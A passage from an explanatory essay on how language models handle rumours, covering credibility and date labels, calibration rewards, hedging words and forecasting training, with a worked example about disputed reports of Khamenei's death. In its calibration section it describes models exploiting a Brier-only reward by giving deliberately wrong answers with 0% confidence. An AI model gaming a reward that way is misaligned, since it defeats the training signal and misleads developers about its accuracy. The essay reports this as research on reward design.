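| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned without labels | 32.9 | 38.3 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned with labels | – | 44.2 | – | 82.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with labels | – | 61.3 | – | 83.5 |
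| LLaMA-2-70B | 43.0 | 27.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1 | 40.8 | 57.9 | 67.3 |

Labels alone had mixed effects, and made the largest LLaMA model much worse at the fake news test. Fine-tuning with labels produced the best scores, but much of the gain on fake news came from ordinary fine-tuning, as the second row shows. With labels in the prompt, LLaMA-2-7B scored 44.2% after fine-tuning on labelled documents and 38.3% after fine-tuning on unlabelled ones. With only 480 questions, part of that six-point gap could be due to chance. The gap on outdated pages was 24 points.

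The fake news test also depends on someone already knowing which articles are fake. The researchers labelled all the fake articles as unreliable and treated reputable news sites as reliable. The results therefore show that a model can learn to follow correct labels, but they don't show whether it can cope with wrong ones.

Labelling documents by credibility has an advantage over deleting the low-credibility ones. Pan and colleagues found that their model, which read labelled documents, did better than models that read only the documents left after deletion. They suggest that imprecise ratings cause some useful documents to be deleted.

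A newer study suggests that models still struggle to ignore a source they have been told is useless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model exam questions with four options, along with one option that another predictor had supposedly chosen. The prompt also stated how accurate this predictor was. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options and its accuracy is a, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the option it chose by

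a ÷ ((1 − a)/3)

At 25% accuracy this factor is 1, so the choice should make no difference. At 0% it is zero, so the model should rule out the chosen option. Both models moved substantially towards that option in both cases, and they moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Marking a rumour as unreliable may therefore reduce its influence less than it should, and including the rumour in the prompt at all could make the model more likely to repeat it.

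### Date labels

Publication dates are simpler than credibility ratings because nobody has to judge the outlet. They also suit rumours, since a correction always comes after the claim. A model given the dates could give more weight to Fars's 12 March denial than to the earlier reports that Khamenei's wife had died.

Pan and colleagues built dates into their labels. They scored each document from 1 to 3 for relevance (R) and for the reliability of its source (S), and calculated

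credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T ÷ threshold⌋, 1), S)

where T is the document's age when someone asks the question, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A document loses one level each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold, and can never score higher than its source.

Lowering the scores of older articles works well when the newest information is the best, as with the current holder of an office, but it could backfire when a rumour returns. Suppose the threshold is 30 days, and a reliable fact-checker refuted a claim 65 days ago. Its article starts at 3 and drops two levels to 1. If a site of medium reliability repeats the claim today in an equally relevant article, that article scores 2 and outranks the correction. This is a realistic danger because many rumours do return. A better rule would record when somebody settled the claim as well as when each page appeared.

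Gao and colleagues also mention work from 2022 that trained "time-aware" models by adding timestamps to documents. A model trained this way could learn that reports from early March describe Khojasteh as dead and that later ones describe her as alive. It might then give the later version when the question includes today's date. This is an inference, and the method works only if the training data extends past the correction.

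### When would a label help with a rumour?

A source label has to identify where a claim began, but a crawler records the address where it found the page, which may be different. Most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found had been copied to other websites, so labels based on addresses would not have shown its origin. Likewise, an anonymous post quoted in a newspaper article would carry the newspaper's label.

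The label also has to predict which claims are true. For the resolved rumours in Zubiaga and colleagues' data, the benchmark without any labels was a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a label divides them into two equal groups, in which 80% and 60% are true. A model that uses those two figures scores

½ × (0.8 × 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20

which is hardly an improvement. If the groups were 95% and 45% true, the score would be 0.15. Nobody seems to have measured how well outlet ratings separate true rumours from false ones while they are still open. In the Iranian case they might not have helped at all, because Iranian media published the false report of one death and the confirmation of the other.

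Most users don't mention a source when they ask a question, and that limits what labels in training can do. If a model has learned how often each kind of source asserts a claim, its answer to an unlabelled question is an average:

P(assert) = Σ P(source) × P(assert | source)

In the earlier example of 200 news articles and 800 social media posts, the average is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 90%, the same as the model would have learned without labels. The model has learned from the labels that news articles express more doubt, but an unlabelled question doesn't prompt it to answer like a news article.

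Training with labels can make short questions harder for a model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels improved performance with long prompts but not with short ones, because the models had become worse at inferring the type of document from a short text. The average score of Gao and colleagues' model also fell from 55.7% to 50.3% when they kept web addresses throughout training and then tested it without them. Leaving the addresses out of the last part of training fixed this, but they did not test the model on claims that sources disagreed about.

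A developer could avoid this by adding a label to every question, as Gao and colleagues did with the trivia site. In the example, a label for news articles would lower the assertion rate from 90% to 55%, but the model would still state the rumour as fact more often than not, because most of the newspapers did.

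## Does training a model to express uncertainty help?

Besides labelling sources, developers can train a model to express uncertainty by rewarding it when its stated confidence turns out to be justified. On questions with known answers, this has greatly reduced overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. This method is mostly untested on rumours, and an unresolved event has no known answer to score the model against.

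### Why models guess

Pretraining produces false statements even when every document is true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods on some subject, and a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000. If 500 of the falsehoods pass, together they take up more than half of the model's total probability, so more than half of what it writes on the subject will be false. In general,

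share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − two corrections

where the statements are an equal mixture of true ones and random falsehoods. The corrections are small when plausible falsehoods far outnumber true statements and the model is calibrated to its training text. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly.

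Errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we would expect a base model to get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

A viral claim poses a different problem from a rare fact because it appears many times in the training data. A model can learn it easily, but it may be false. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze them formally. Their rare-fact result probably applies better to small details of a news event that only one report mentions, such as a victim's age.

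The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, about testing, also applies to rumours. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

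*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work for general readers, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The first declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right, and got 26% wrong. The second declined 1%, got 24% right, and got 75% wrong. A ranking by accuracy therefore places the second model higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

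Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and OpenAI's two models would score −4 and −51 per hundred questions. With a target of 90%, it costs nine. (For 75% the paper gives a cost of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric".

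A stated target works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose repetition has made a model 90% confident in a group of rumours of which 70% are true. With a target of 75%, a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The model would answer, because at 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer. The actual average would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points.

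### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also ask the model for a number and score it. If a claim is true with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model assigns probability q to claims of which a fraction p are true, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's choice of q affects only the last term, so the error is lowest when q = p. A model that gives 90% to rumours of which 70% are true has an average error of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as if it answered 50% every time.

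If this penalty is the only reward, a model that chooses its own answers can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because the other term, p(1 − p), is also zero when p is zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding one point for a correct answer. When the model's stated confidence equals p, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

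If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a hard question, the model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that training a model to report calibrated confidence can make it less accurate. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the reward was one point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty, accuracy on one set of reading questions was 53% for easy questions and 10% for hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Doubling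 the penalty did not reduce accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues also prove that confidence targets and the Brier reward belong to the same family. Suppose a model states confidence c, and a grader scores it at every possible target t, counting it as having answered whenever c is above t. If the grader weights each target by 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one earns −c². This is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

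### How well the reward works, and how far it transfers

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. One experiment used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state its confidence. A second experiment used mathematics problems.

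| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, rewarded for correctness only | Accuracy, Brier reward added | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, Brier reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

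The gains carried over only partly to new subjects, including trivia, science and common sense. On these, the model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, much lower than the untrained model's 0.40. But 0.21 is still about as large as the gap between 90% confidence and 70% accuracy in the example above.

Most of the improvement came from the Brier reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

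Of these tests, HotpotQA with paragraphs removed is the closest to a rumour, because the model had to notice that it lacked evidence. But removing paragraphs took evidence away, whereas a viral rumour adds plenty of text that looks like evidence. The researchers also knew the answer to every question, which may not be possible for a contested event.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in answers that could not all be true. On new subjects the total was often above 100%. A model with this fault might give 70% to a report that someone has died and, when asked again, 60% to a report that she is alive.

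Later work has extended the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to spread probability over several answers, which would suit an attack with several conflicting death tolls. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards confidence stated about the reasoning as well as about the answer. Both still compare answers with a known solution. Tan and colleagues state this assumption. They leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence, a question that matters a great deal for rumours.

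### Words of doubt

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether 13 models used phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" consistently. The researchers measured a model's internal confidence in each sentence as the share of further sampled answers to the same question that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. Readers could learn to interpret even an unusual use of "perhaps" if the model always used the word at about the same level of confidence.

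The phrases carried little information. Within a dataset, the standard deviation between phrases was only 8–29% of their average confidence, depending on the model. The meaning of a phrase also shifted between tasks. When the researchers used a phrase's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was 8–16 points on the same task and 12–29 points on a different one.

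Models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Excluding the unhedged sentences reduced the rank correlation between tasks from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a reader may learn something from whether a model hedges, but very little from whether it uses "probably" or "possibly".

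Readers interpret these words loosely too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Post-training once discouraged models from expressing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score answers during post-training. They had it score possible openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human preferences used to train such programs leaned slightly the same way, with words of doubt in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

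These findings are dated, since the models are from 2023. The reward model also scored only the openings, so its scores don't show how it would have rated a full answer that gave reasons for doubt. But the experiments with readers are still relevant. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with words like "I'm certain". When an answer expressed doubt, they chose to look the matter up about 90% of the time. Readers therefore probably take a rumour stated without attribution as certain, even if the answer doesn't express certainty.

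Hedging can also become a stylistic habit. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. Expressions that sound doubtful without pointing to any evidence were twice as common in the models' essays. The models had been instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain part of the difference.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

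Much of this work tries to make a model's words match its internal confidence, which helps only if that confidence is sound. If a rumour has filled the training text, the model may repeat it in nine out of ten sampled answers, and a method that measures confidence by agreement among answers would report a misleading 90%. In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, more false text produced more false answers but did not produce more ambiguous ones, which suggests that the model's internal state may give little indication that an answer is false.

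In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an answer into separate claims and give each its own confidence, based on agreement between samples, the model's own assessment or both. With GPT-4o, the calibration error was 0.006 on trivia but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. They explain that the model stated falsehoods fluently and confidently, and that their method passed on this mistaken confidence.

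The contrast is slightly less clear than it looks, because the trivia figure relied entirely on agreement between samples and the TruthfulQA figure entirely on the model's own assessment. Not every model had the problem, since DeepSeek-R1's error on TruthfulQA was only 0.066. Having a second model question GPT-4o about its answer reduced the error to 0.112. Such questioning can expose contradictions, but it may not help much with a consistent false report that nobody has yet disputed.

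Another response would be to train a model to hedge everything about the news. That would bring its assertion rate to zero but hide the difference between established facts and rumours. Suppose half of the claims in a model's answers are well established, and 98% of them are true, while the other half are rumours, of which 70% are true. A model that assigns every claim an 84% probability of being true is perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.134. A model that assigns 98% to the established claims and 70% to the rumours is also calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.115.

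The difference in score looks small, but it matters a lot to readers. If they respond as the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study did, they will either check every sentence, including those about undisputed facts, or learn to ignore the hedges.

### Learning from questions that resolve later

Researchers can train a model on events that were uncertain at the time. They give it a question and the evidence available on a certain date, ask for a probability, and reward it once the outcome is known. The reward depends on what happened, regardless of how popular a claim was. If 70% of the rumours in training prove true, a model that keeps giving them a 90% probability will lose reward until it lowers its estimates. This makes the approach more promising for rumours than training a model to report its existing confidence.

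So far, researchers have trained models to express uncertainty mainly for forecasting. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the negative Brier score as the reward. When the model gave no usable probability, it received the worst possible penalty, 1, under one rule and 0.25, the same as for answering 50%, under another.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that one model of that size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. But the typical gains are modest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two early projects improved Brier scores by 5–10%, which would lower a score of 0.21 to between 0.19 and 0.20. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which is the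 wrong direction for an open rumour, and suggests stopping training early.

Other projects have varied the questions and the timing:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated questions from news articles and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. It became competitive with much larger models of the time, and its better calibration carried over to other kinds of task.
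- *Future-as-Label* (2026) tested a trained model on 500 generated questions and on 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than those from methods that only changed the prompt or combined several samples.
- *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions, rewarding them as the events resolved. Over eight days of training, forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

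A model may have seen the outcome of a resolved question in pretraining, in which case, according to the survey, the test measures memory. Live questions avoid this problem. Answers can also leak through news searches. Karkar and Chopra limited their search by date but still occasionally found articles published after the question was written. If the question were about a rumour, a single article correcting it would give away the answer.

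None of these projects seems to have tested whether the training helps with conflicting reports about past events. Judging such reports and forecasting both require weighing incomplete evidence, but a forecaster can often rely on how frequently similar events occur, while someone judging a rumour has to work out who could know the facts, who is repeating whom and who has a reason to lie. Nel's results on KalshiBench show that models can be overconfident about forecasts too, so the two tasks have at least that problem in common.

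Developers who train a model on rumours would also need to wait long enough for false ones to be resolved. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, false rumours took a median of over 14 hours to resolve, compared with two hours for true ones. A developer who collected outcomes for only six hours would therefore include more than half of the true rumours but fewer than half of the false ones, and the model would learn to be too trusting. Waiting several weeks would remove most of this bias.

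Waiting for outcomes doesn't help with disputes that never resolve. About a third of the rumour threads in those data had no outcome. A model trained on the rest would learn that about 70% of rumours are true. Nobody knows what share of the unresolved rumours were true, but if it was only 40%, the model's estimates for them would be 30 points too high on average, and no reward would ever correct the error. Training against the judgement of experts who had read the same evidence would at least provide a target, but the model would learn the experts' biases along with their caution.

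### What a good answer could look like

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* leaves out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Yet people who ask a chatbot about the news usually get several sentences. Suppose someone had asked on the evening of 28 February 2026 whether Khamenei was dead. A well-calibrated answer might have read:

> Israel and the United States bombed Tehran today. It is not yet established whether the strikes killed Ali Khamenei. Israeli officials say they did, and President Trump has announced his death. Iran's foreign ministry says he is safe. All three governments are parties to the war. Videos of street celebrations are circulating from several Iranian cities, but people may be celebrating the announcement without knowing whether it is true. Confirmation by Iranian state media, or new footage of Khamenei that can be dated, would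 probably settle the question.

The answer states the bombing as fact because neither side disputed it. It attributes each claim about the death to whoever made it and mentions their stake in the matter. It treats the videos as evidence of what people believed, and it ends with what to look for next.

A blanket hedge would have been shorter but worse. "Reports suggest that strikes may have hit Tehran and that Khamenei may have been killed" casts as much doubt on the bombing as on the death, and leaves out Iran's denial. By Sunday morning, Iranian state media had confirmed the death, so the careful answer's "it is not yet established" would have been underconfident.

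The example gives no estimate of how likely the death was. A model with a good record on similar questions could add a probability, which would give the reader more information. Without such a record, readers might take the number to be more precise than the evidence allows.

This format would have given less protection against the false report about Khamenei's wife. On 5 March, a careful answer could have said that Iranian media had reported her death, and that sentence would have remained true after Fars's denial. But there was no denial to quote yet, and many readers would reasonably have concluded that she was dead. To convey real doubt, the model would have had to add that the reports came from media in a country at war and that it had found no independent confirmation.

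A developer can grade parts of such an answer before anyone knows the truth. For example, it is possible to check whether Iran's foreign ministry said that Khamenei was safe, even while his death is in dispute. A developer could split each answer into claims, as Abbasli and colleagues do, and check every attribution against the documents the model had read. The reward could then penalise missing or invented attributions, disputed claims stated as fact, and needless hedges on facts that all sides accept. This would supply a training signal for disputes that never resolve, though it would not teach a model how likely a disputed claim is to be true. No published experiment seems to have tried this on real rumours.
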